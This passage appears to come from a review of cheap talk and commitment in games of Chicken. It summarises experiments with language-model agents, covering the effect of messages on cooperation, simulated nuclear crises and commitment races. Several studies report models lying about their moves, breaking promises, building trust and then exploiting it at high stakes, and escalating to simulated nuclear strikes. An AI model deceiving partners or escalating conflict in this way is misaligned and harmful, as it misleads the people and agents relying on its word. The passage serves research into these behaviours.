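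The latest message mattered even less for the other models. For Falcon, a real message had about the same effect as the irrelevant text, and for Granite and Gemma it had almost none. Yet Granite's switching in real play fell by 73.5 points. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the effect of earlier messages, or of the agent's own, may have built up over the rounds. The models did respond to content to some extent, because the irrelevant text made all four more erratic when it appeared to come from the partner.

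The effect of a message also depended on the partner's last move. In a second set of replays, the partner had either cooperated or not in the previous round, and then sent either a friendly message about mutual benefit or a selfish one about its own score. Compared with the friendly message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points after a cooperative move and lowered it by 24.3 points after an uncooperative one. In Snowdrift, the partner's last move also affected how Falcon and Granite responded to messages, but not how Qwen did. Duffy and Feltovich found something similar in people, who coordinated less well when a sender's words conflicted with the sender's record.

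In a third experiment, with Qwen and Falcon playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates friendly messages from selfish ones, and removed it whenever the model chose an action. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen's switching rose from 6% to 70%. This suggests that the models' steadiness depends on the activity that registers what kind of message they have read. But the researchers did not check whether removing a random direction had the same effect, or repeat the test in Snowdrift.

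Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, found that plain-language messages had no discernible effect on cooperation when GPT-4o played a single round of a game. They call the game Snowdrift, but the payoffs they print are ordered like those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Messages solved the problem of cycling for Qwen and Granite, but agents cannot fall into a cycle in a single round.

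### Larger gains in other games

Messages have strongly affected how language models play games in which each player has reason to fear an attack. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had two agents choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended at the first attack or after ten periods, a limit the agents did not know. Each agent's payoff was highest for attacking alone, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and lowest for being attacked while doing nothing. This is the payoff order of the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than Chicken.

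Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games in silence and 20 with a public log of messages. War broke out in 65% of the silent games and 42.5% of the others. The change was entirely in wars that both sides started:

| Outcome | Silence (80 games) | Messages (80 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 28 | 46 |
| One side attacked | 25 | 27 |
| Both sides attacked | 27 | 7 |

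Individual models differed widely from this average. The reported rates imply that messages cut wars from 15 games in 20 to 6 for GPT-5 Mini and from 18 to 10 for Gemini, but only from 19 to 18 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet never attacked, with or without messages. GPT-5 openly argued for attack or pre-emption in nearly half of its public messages. In other games, it proposed that any side wishing to attack announce it one round ahead.

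Communication seems to have reduced war because agents who knew they would be able to talk were less likely to attack at the outset. Chupilkin credits signalling and reciprocity instead. However, in each condition all but one of the wars began in the first period, and agents could not read each other's messages until the second. Of the 29 games without communication that got through the first period peacefully, only one later ended in war, so there was almost nothing left for messages to prevent.

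Mutual attack, the equivalent of a crash, fell from 34% of games to 9%. If crashes fell as much in Chicken, the game would be much safer. The remaining one-sided outcomes would also be less harmful in Chicken, because a player who yields to a tough opponent does better than one who resists.

The agents' reasons for attacking make this hard to rely on. GPT-5 wrote in its private notes that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff. In Chicken, only a player who goes straight can get the worst payoff, so a model that reasons this way will swerve without any reassurance. This is consistent with the cross-provider study, where models took few risks in the silent games. Reassurance does little to restrain players who go straight out of greed, as Bornstein and Gilula found with people.

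Chupilkin also found that every game ended in war when agents knew there would be exactly ten periods and could not communicate. Several agents reasoned backwards that attacking is best in the last period, so there is nothing to preserve in the period before, and so on to the start. This argument doesn't carry over to Chicken, because the last round has more than one equilibrium and players can choose between them to reward or punish earlier moves.

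For example, suppose two players play the working example twice. They agree to swerve in the first round and play the mixed equilibrium in the second. If one of them goes straight in the first round instead, that player yields in the second while the other goes straight. Keeping the agreement is worth 6 + 4.67 = 10.67 and breaking it is worth 7 + 2 = 9, so neither player gains by breaking it. The players' second-round choices form an equilibrium in either case. Agents could use ordinary messages to agree on a plan like this, and it would protect them from crashes in the first round. None of these experiments tested whether language models can do so.

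### One word in a Stag Hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, report an even larger effect in a four-player Stag Hunt. Everyone got 10 points if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise, stag hunters got nothing and hare hunters got 3 points. In groups made up of four different models, nobody hunted the stag without communication. When each agent could first broadcast a single word, cooperation rose to 48.3%. GPT-4o and o1-preview went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

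The channel raised cooperation in some groups, but not in those with two pairs of related models, where 52.2% of choices were cooperative without it and 50.0% with it. This suggests that the channel helped agents that could not otherwise guess what their partners would do.

In this game, hunting the stag is worthwhile if a hunter thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other three will all hunt it too. Any message that raises this estimate makes cooperation more attractive. In Chicken, the same reassurance has the opposite effect. If you think the other player in the working example is equally likely to swerve or go straight, swerving is worth 4 to you and going straight 3.5. If a friendly message persuades you that the other player is 90% likely to swerve, swerving is worth 5.6 and going straight 6.3, so going straight becomes the better choice.

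Lorè and colleagues' agents did not take advantage of each other in this way. They went straight in 38% of Snowdrift rounds without messages and only 16% with them. But they were playing against copies of themselves over many rounds, where going straight could invite retaliation. A different kind of opponent could exploit agents that yield 84% of the time. If they did not react, an opponent that always went straight would earn about 4.2 points per round against them, compared with the 2.81 that they earned from each other.

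Madmoun and Lahlou also describe a game in which messages made agents cooperate more but earn less. In each round, four agents chose how much of 20 tokens to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each token it put in. Afterwards, agents could pay one token to destroy three of another's. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 tokens to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents signalling an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

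When the multiplier was 4, agents lost nothing by contributing, since each token came back in full. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs by about 5%. Chicken is closer to the first case, because an agent whose partner is sure to yield gets a lower payoff if it yields too. A higher rate of yielding therefore does not by itself show that messages have made agents better off, and an evaluation should also report crashes and each side's payoff.

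### Two robots at a doorway

Physical encounters offer options that these text games lack. Suppose two delivery robots, each with an onboard language model, meet on either side of a doorway that fits only one at a time. They can talk before they move. Each would rather go first, but if both advance, they block each other.

If both robots work for the same hospital and share the aim of getting the more urgent delivery through first, a robot carrying clean towels gains nothing by claiming to carry blood for a transfusion. Each can honestly state its task, and the robot with the less urgent delivery waits. The robots still have to coordinate, but they no longer have the conflict of interest that defines Chicken.

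Now suppose the two robots belong to rival delivery companies. Each wants the other to wait, however urgent its own task is, so both will claim to be in a hurry. Baliga and Morris proved that talk conveys no information in this situation. The robots would do better to discuss facts that both can check, such as which of them is closer to the door, or to follow a rule that their makers agreed on in advance. If no checkable fact separates them, they could toss a coin by message, using sealed digits if they speak in turn.

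Automatic brakes would also change the stakes by turning a collision into a standoff, which is much less harmful but may be more common. If a standoff is worth 1 in the working example, where a crash is worth 0, each robot in the mixed equilibrium advances half the time, up from a third. The robots then block each other in a quarter of their meetings and average 4 each. A coin toss would raise that average to 4.5 and remove the standoffs, so both companies should prefer it.

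Robots that meet every day could also learn whose claims to trust, and a visible record might make them more honest, as it did with Duffy and Feltovich's senders. But an agent can also use a good record to make one large deception believable. Three leading models built up reputations and then exploited them in the simulated nuclear crises of *Shall we play a game*, a paper from King's College London.

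## Signals, bluffs and escalation in simulated crises

Signals can make a crash more likely even when both players want to avoid one. One way is by raising the price of backing down. Suppose two governments are playing the working example, and each publicly threatens to go straight. With allies and voters watching, a government that yields now loses face as well as the dispute. Call the payoff for yielding to a tough opponent s, which is normally 2. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes straight with probability 1/(1 + s). If the threats lower s to 1 for both players, this probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and crashes rise from one game in nine to one in four. If s falls below 0, yielding is worse than crashing. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both players go straight. (Threats like these are no longer cheap talk, because they change the payoffs.)

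Signalling restraint has a different danger. Opponents put pressure on a player with a reputation for yielding, and they learn to ignore its warnings. Nobody crashes as long as that player keeps yielding, but if it ever stops, its opponents will crash into it.

An agent can also keep its word when the stakes are low and break it when they are high. This tactic has limited use in Chicken, because if you convince the other player that you will swerve, they go straight, and if you then go straight too, you both get 0. Such a betrayal helps only in games that reward surprising the opponent.

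### A tournament of nuclear crises

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a longer simulation in which models could announce one thing and do another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

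On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. Both came from the same ladder of 30 options, and they did not have to match. Payne gave each option a score, which the models could not see:

| Score | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
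| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, deployments, tests and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 and 950 | Threat of a strategic strike, then a final warning |
| 1,000 | Strategic nuclear war |

Both sides acted at the same time. Each could see the other's signals and actions from the last five turns, and major betrayals stayed visible for longer. An action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

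Payne at one point describes signals as communication within a turn, but in the detailed procedure each side sees the other's signal only on the following turn. Under that procedure, a signal could not affect the opponent's reply to the move it announced. It could only add to the sender's record, unlike the announcements in Farrell's model or in Duffy and Feltovich's experiments.

### How much of this was Chicken

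The models often reasoned as if they were playing Chicken, but the scoring did not match Chicken's payoffs. After each turn, the side that chose the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Suppose your opponent uses a tactical nuclear weapon, which has a value of 450. If you stay at 100, you lose territory. If you match the strike, you keep your territory, although both armies suffer. On territory alone, the best reply to escalation is to escalate too, whereas in Chicken the best reply is to yield. Payne compares the structure to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

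The simulation most resembles Chicken at the top of the ladder, where a game would end in mutual destruction if both sides chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn. But every game in the tournament was won on territory. Payne notes that the code did not specify what the leaders should value, so each model had to judge how bad a nuclear war would be.

The scenarios also discouraged yielding. According to the prompt for one, backing down would make allies reconsider their security commitments. In another, the declining power was told that backing down would set off challenges around the world. When Claude played itself in a crisis of the second type, one side wrote that retreating from the other's nuclear posturing would show every rival that pressure worked. It then chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, at 725. The model was clearly matching a threat to save face, but its reason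 for doing so came from the prompt.

### Signals and actions

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. The table shows how often each model kept to its signals, and breaks Claude's record down by the level of the action:

| | Matched the signal | Went further | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |
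| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Claude, actions below 200 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Claude, actions from 200 to 500 | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| Claude, actions above 500 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Payne thinks Claude's figures show a strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it when they are high. Some of Claude's private notes support this. In one quoted by King's College London, Claude wrote that its rivals probably expected more restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit their mistake. In the fortieth and last turn of a game against GPT-5.2, when Claude had no further use for a reputation, it signalled a forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) but threatened to destroy its opponent's cities (850).

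The measure exaggerates the pattern, though. All the conventional options lie within 100 points of each other, so a model could announce sanctions (30), launch a ground offensive (70) and still count as honest. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring options are 75 to 150 points apart, and a difference of one step counted as a broken signal. Sorting by the action rather than the signal exaggerates the pattern further, because an unusually severe action is more likely to exceed the signal that preceded it. Claude may well have been less honest at high stakes, but these percentages can't show by how much.

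GPT-5.2 showed how restraint can invite pressure. In games without a deadline, it mostly signalled restraint and then showed it, and it lost all four of its games against the other models despite having the larger share of nuclear power. Opponents rated its resolve as highly credible 51% of the time, the highest rate of the three models, but they were confident that it would hold back.

The most dramatic example of a model exploiting its reputation is unclear, because the model signalled its attack honestly. In a game against Gemini in which defeat meant the fall of the regime, GPT-5.2 repeatedly signalled stronger action than it took. On turn 18, for example, it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but carried out a conventional assault (80). On turn 19, Gemini predicted another conventional move, and GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack that the simulation recorded as strategic nuclear war. Payne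 describes GPT-5.2 as having weaponised its reputation, but on that turn it both signalled and chose 725, and an accident raised the result to 1,000. Gemini could not see the signal in time, and had learned from earlier turns to discount such warnings anyway.

At every level, Gemini sometimes escalated more than it had signalled and sometimes less, and it described its unpredictability as a tool. It won only a third of its games against the other two models, so being unpredictable does not seem to have worked very well.

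### Replies to threats

Opponents stepped down on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those at the tactical threshold of 450. An appendix gives 14% (4 of 28), counting only turns at 450 or above that had a later turn to compare. Payne's summary for King's College London gives 25% as the rate for replies to tactical use, but in the paper that rate covers all nuclear-level actions. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" had similar results, with opponents stepping down after 77 of 285 (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out.

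Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. Most of the threats did not make opponents step down, but Payne does not compare how often opponents stepped down after a nuclear threat with how often they did so after a conventional move. The threats may have helped if the rate after conventional moves was 10%, but they probably backfired if it was 40%.

The larger gap in the design is that every game in the tournament included signals, so the results cannot show whether signalling made the crises more or less dangerous. Chupilkin's experiment compared games with and without messages, and there were fewer wars in the games with messages, though the game was much simpler.

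No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their original positions, which happened 45 times, in about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Both are possible, but a simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a concession widened the gap between the two actions and so lost territory for no gain. Agents trained or prompted for a game in which yielding avoids a worse outcome might behave differently, as the cautious models in the cross-provider study of Chicken did.

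### What happened in 95% of games

Many news reports said that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. In the main account of the results, Payne gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which does not require firing a weapon. A later discussion of the nuclear taboo gives the same figure for tactical use, which Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported as 20 games out of 21.

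The two statements are compatible. The rates for each model imply that only one side in one game never reached nuclear signalling, so both sides reached it in the other 20 games. In GPT-5.2's game against itself, neither side went beyond signalling, which leaves 20 games in which someone could have crossed the tactical threshold. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75% of games, which matches the average of the per-side rates for Claude (86%), Gemini (79%) and GPT-5.2 (64%).

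"Tactical use" is a loose label because Payne's threshold covers every action at 450 or above, including strategic threats and final warnings, which do not involve a strike. The counts also include accidents, at least at the top of the ladder, where both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars began as lesser moves that accidents escalated. The best-supported claim is that at least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 of the 21 games.

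### Deadlines

Twelve of the games had a fixed deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine had only the general limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
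| GPT-5.2's median peak action | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's games with an action at 450 or above | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 was behind in the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits and reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover. It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

A deadline like this lowers s, the payoff for yielding, just as a loss of face does. A side that yields earlier can still hope to recover, but yielding on the last turn of a winner-takes-all contest means losing everything, so s falls towards the crash payoff or below it. An agent that reliably swerves in ordinary Chicken could then go straight without reasoning any differently, and safety tests that leave out deadlines would miss this.

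Deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups also used different scenarios. One deadline prompt said that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another said that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

### When both sides are believed

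Payne argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, and cites the games that models played against themselves. The two Claudes had high credibility and reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high credibility, but their game lasted all 40 turns and never went past nuclear signalling. The two Geminis had low credibility, reached the nuclear level on the first turn and finished in nine turns.

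So high credibility went with both the fastest finish and the slowest. Each model played only one game, each in a different scenario, so the contrast could easily have other explanations. It does fit the theory, in which the effect of credibility depends on what the players credibly commit to doing. In Chicken, two agents who always keep their word are safe if one announces "straight" and the other "swerve", but they are certain to crash if both announce "straight".

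### Accidents that nobody explained

Accidents occurred on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. They matter because signals can bring both sides close to the top of the escalation ladder, where a small accident does the most harm. A side that stays at the nuclear level for ten turns, with a 10% risk of an accident each turn, has a 65% chance of at least one. Models reached strategic nuclear war three times, twice by accident after GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 and 950 on the ladder, and once because Gemini chose it deliberately.

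The prompts invited models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. Opponents attributed accidental moves to the other side's aggressive character.

Explaining that the escalation was an accident might not have helped much, because a side that had escalated on purpose would also want to say so. An agent could make the claim more believable by stepping down at once and giving back what it had gained, which a deliberate aggressor would be less willing to do. Logs that both sides can check would be even better evidence.

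### Whether the models or the games are to blame

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, trace the escalation to the text that models learn from. Writing on nuclear strategy deals mostly with threats, commitment and resolve, and covers ending a war or living with defeat much less. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in the training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence of how models behave, not of how people would act in a crisis.

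League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games leads AI players to escalate. In their own wargame, two nuclear-armed states faced a crisis over a disputed border. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis and went no further than nuclear demonstrations. They did so again after League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

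League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, which may also have mattered. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying the goals and the move format separately.

The training text probably contributes, but it can't be the only cause. GPT-5.2 had the same training in the games where it held back as in those where it launched nuclear strikes, and League and Dawson's players became aggressive after a change of instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other language-model simulations in which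 nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemates were common. Payne's rules made stalemates less likely because a five-point lead ended the game.

This is fairly good news for developers, because goals and rules are easier to change than training data. But the objective that set off League and Dawson's third game was ordinary, since most people who send an agent to negotiate will tell it to settle the matter on their terms.

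### Lies in simpler games

Simpler games make it easier to see when models lie. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested eight older models in two-player, two-action games. The model chose an action in secret and wrote a message, and then the other player chose. The instructions did not suggest lying. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins exactly when the other loses, Claude Opus misstated its action in 32 of 144 trials and GPT-4 Turbo in 23. When the other player had already chosen, so a lie could achieve nothing, these numbers fell to 5 and 0. Five of the eight models showed a significant drop of this kind.

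The models also lied in the Stag Hunt. In 164 of 172 lies, the model said it would take the cooperative action and then took the safe one. Aumann called such promises worthless because of this behaviour. Taylor and Bergen did not test Chicken, where players are tempted to make false claims of toughness. Reminding the models that lying is wrong eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's lies in Matching Pennies, but Llama 3 70B still lied in 58 trials, down from 71.

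Broken promises are not always harmful. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had supposedly promised and what the other players had promised, then asked them to act. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, and most models usually did so without mentioning it in their reasoning. One of the six games was the Volunteer's Dilemma, a relative of Chicken for larger groups, in which one player must give up some payoff or everyone suffers a large loss. If nobody has promised to volunteer, a player who breaks their word and volunteers saves the whole group. In the working example, if both players have announced "straight" and one swerves instead, the payoffs rise from 0 each to 2 and 7.

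In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents made their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, made public announcements one after another, and then acted. How often they broke their promises depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who made the least effort, but did so 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

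When agents broke their word, they had often planned to. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT-5.2 had privately planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke. The share it broke rose from 10% in the first round to more than a third by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to rely on others to volunteer. If several agents do this at once, there may be no volunteer. For example, if two agents have offered to volunteer and each independently drops out 35% of the time, both drop out in about 12% of cases.

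An agent that lies often can still be predictable. In a game about whether to go to a bar that might be crowded, Llama 4 Maverick did the opposite of what it announced 98.6% of the time, so a listener who knew this could predict its action almost perfectly. The risk arises when agents interpret announcements differently. In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk, which led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

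An agent can also mislead its partner without any sign that it planned to. In one exchange in *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of apologies in a repeated cooperation game, Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation. A partner that believes such a message will be wrong about the next move, whether the agent was lying or confused.

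### Agreements in a conquest game

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, studied promises in a setting with more room for diplomacy. Four players, each with a secret objective, competed for territory in a game based on Risk. They could negotiate in private, but nothing enforced their agreements. A mixed pool of language models sent deceptive messages in 20.2% of negotiations, judging by their private reasoning, and kept 70.2% of their agreements. Human players from the researchers' university kept 65.4%, but the difference was not significant.

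Negotiating helped the models win. They won 22.2% of games when they could negotiate and 12.3% when O'Neill and colleagues barred them from it. Encouraging a model to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%. Deceptive messages then appeared in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%, but it still kept 62% of its agreements, down from 71%. Much of the deception must therefore have involved something other than breaking agreements, such as hiding an objective.

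Only one player could win, so these gains meant fewer wins for the other three. The study shows that a developer who tunes agents to win against today's models has an incentive to make them less honest, but it does not show whether negotiation made the games less destructive. By contrast, limiting a model to one negotiating partner raised the share of agreements it kept from 71% to 77%. Its win rate fell to 16.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

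## Binding oneself first, and what happens when both sides can

The agents in these experiments could always go back on what they had announced. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a player can win by visibly giving up this freedom. One of his examples is a driver who speeds up until it is too late to stop. If the other driver realises this, they have to yield, which gives the committed driver a payoff of 7 in the working example. Schelling used a phrase from accident law to describe the tactic, saying that it leaves the other driver with the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. He had the idea in graduate school and, according to his short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, saw it at work over the next five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

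The sacrifice has to be irreversible. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and who bets someone $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the other party to the bet a small sum to cancel it. If they refuse, the seller can threaten to sell for $16,000, which would leave them with nothing. A commitment that somebody can cancel may therefore just move the bargaining to that person. If a developer or user can change an AI agent's instructions, opponents may pressure the developer or user instead of the agent.

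The other side also has to learn of the commitment in time and understand it. Suppose two people bargain by letter, and each is bound as soon as they sign. Both may sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives. Schelling points out that someone who can't receive messages may have an advantage, because no message can deter them from committing. In the working example, if neither player can see the other's commitment, committing to go straight is the same as going straight, and crashes stay at 1/9.

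Finally, the other side must still be free to yield. If it has already bound itself to go straight, a second commitment makes the crash certain.

### When both sides can commit

Suppose both players in the working example decide at the same time whether to wait or commit to going straight. If only one commits, the other sees it and swerves. If neither commits, they play the mixed equilibrium, worth 4.67 to each.

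| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 4.67, 4.67 | 2, 7 |
| You commit | 7, 2 | 0, 0 (crash) |

The decision to commit is itself a game of Chicken, but with a smaller reward for mutual restraint. It again has two equilibria in which the players do different things, and a symmetric one in which each commits with probability q, chosen so that committing and waiting are equally good:

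7(1 − q) = 2q + (14/3)(1 − q)

The solution is q = 7/13, or about 54%. Both players commit in 49/169 of games and crash. Neither commits in 36/169, and a ninth of these games also end in a crash, which adds 4/169. The total crash rate is 53/169, or about 31%, compared with 11% when neither player can commit. Each player's expected payoff falls from 4.67 to 42/13, or about 3.23, even though either player would gain from being the only one able to commit.

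The symmetric result depends on v, the value to each player of the outcome when nobody commits. Each player commits with probability q = (7 − v)/(9 − v). If players could count on both swerving when nobody commits, v would be 6 and each would commit only a third of the time. The coin toss described earlier, worth 4.5, hardly helps. It prevents every crash between players who haven't committed, but each player then commits with probability 5/9, so both commit and crash in 31% of games. To help, the coin toss has to decide who swerves before either player can commit.

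China and India made something like a double commitment before their war in 1962. Baliga and Sjöström describe how both armies began moving into largely unoccupied border regions in 1958 and 1959, partly for domestic political reasons. Neither government wanted a war, but neither could back down once its troops were in place.

### When a costlier conflict makes challenges more likely

A worse crash discourages commitment in the working example. If the crash payoff is −20, each player commits about 5% of the time and they crash in one game in 234. This is still more than twice the rate without commitment, one in 529.

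Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a simpler game with the same property. Two players each decide whether to claim an asset worth V, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses c. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player claims the asset with probability V/(V + c). With V = 99, raising c from 1 to 99 reduces the chance of a fight from 98% to 25%, but it raises each player's average loss from fighting from about 1 to about 25, so making fights rarer doesn't always reduce the total harm.

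Making conflict more harmful to the players can also make fights more common, as in the earlier bargaining model from Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*. Two players each hold part of a disputed territory, and each privately knows how great a burden it would bear by challenging the other. They simultaneously decide whether to challenge, which means claiming a larger share and irrevocably committing to fight unless the other side concedes. If both challenge, they fight. If only one does, the other sees the claim and either concedes or fights.

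The challenger does best by claiming the most that the opponent would give up to avoid a fight. A more damaging war raises that amount, but it also makes a challenge more dangerous, because the other side may be challenging too.

One of the paper's examples shows how these effects compare. Each side starts with half the territory. Losing that half would cost it 0.75, and gaining the other half would be worth 0.25. The cost of making a challenge is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side has an even chance of winning a war and taking everything. Baliga and Sjöström set the cost of war at 0.5. The other rows apply their formulas to different costs:

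| Cost of war to each side | Share a challenger claims | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 14% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 14% | 2.0% |

As the cost rises, war becomes more likely until challengers are claiming the whole territory. After that they have nothing more to claim, so further increases only deter them.

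The simple mixed equilibrium gives the opposite result because the winner's payoff stays at 7 however bad the crash is. Suppose lowering the crash payoff from 0 to −2 lets the winner take 2 more from the loser, so the winner gets 9 and the loser gets 0. Compared with swerving, going straight now gains a player 3 against a swerver and loses 2 against someone going straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes straight with probability 3/5, and crashes rise from 11% to 36%. If the crash payoff then falls to −20 but the winner can't take any more from the loser, the probability of going straight drops to 3/23 and crashes fall to 1.7%.

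Harsher penalties for deadlock should therefore be safer when agents are deciding something fixed, such as which robot goes through a door first. They are riskier when agents choose how much to demand, as when haggling over a price or a share of the road.

Commitments to extreme demands are especially dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström summarise a model by Ellingsen and Miettinen in which commitments carry a small payoff penalty and don't always succeed. Both sides always try to commit to the largest possible demand, because a player facing a demand for everything has little to lose by committing too. If attempts nearly always succeed, nearly every negotiation therefore ends in conflict. In the working example, yielding still gives a payoff of 2, so each side has a reason not to commit.

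Repeated dealings can restrain both sides. Baliga and Sjöström add a second period to their example and find that nobody challenges in the first if both sides care about the two periods equally. A side that lost territory would fight harder to get it back, so early gains aren't worth having. This restraint disappears if the sides care only about the present, as agents that meet once might.

### Being faster

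So far, two players who both try to commit have always crashed. In practice, one may commit first and leave the other time to yield. Baliga and Sjöström mention this possibility in a footnote but leave it out of their model for simplicity. Including it makes a large difference in the working example. Suppose that when both players try to commit, there is some chance that they tie and crash, and otherwise each is equally likely to be first.

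| Chance of a tie | Each tries to commit | Crashes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | 31% | 3.23 |
| 75% | 73% | 40% | 2.73 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 4.05 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.50 |

As ties become less common, the game at first gets more dangerous, because trying to commit becomes less risky and both players do it more often. Once ties happen less than 5/9 of the time, both always try. Crashes don't fall below the 11% of ordinary play until ties happen less than 1/9 of the time. Seeing the other side's commitments slightly better could therefore make the game more dangerous.

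The result is very different if one side is reliably faster. Suppose that when both try to commit, agent A is first 90% of the time, agent B is first 2% of the time, and they tie the remaining 8%. B then gets 1.94 on average from trying to commit and 2 from waiting, so it waits. A always commits, they never crash, and A gets 7 and B gets 2. More generally, the slower agent should wait unless its chance of being first is more than two fifths of the chance of a tie.

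A clear difference in speed is thus safer than an even contest, but the faster agent takes nearly all the benefit. The difference makes the game safer only if the agents agree about which of them is faster. If each thinks it is the faster one, both commit. Since the faster agent's payoff is 5 higher than the slower one's, both also have a strong incentive to speed up, for example by thinking less before they commit.

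### Commitment races between advanced AI systems

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this incentive could lead advanced AI systems into disaster. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. The first of these agents to commit can largely control what the others do.

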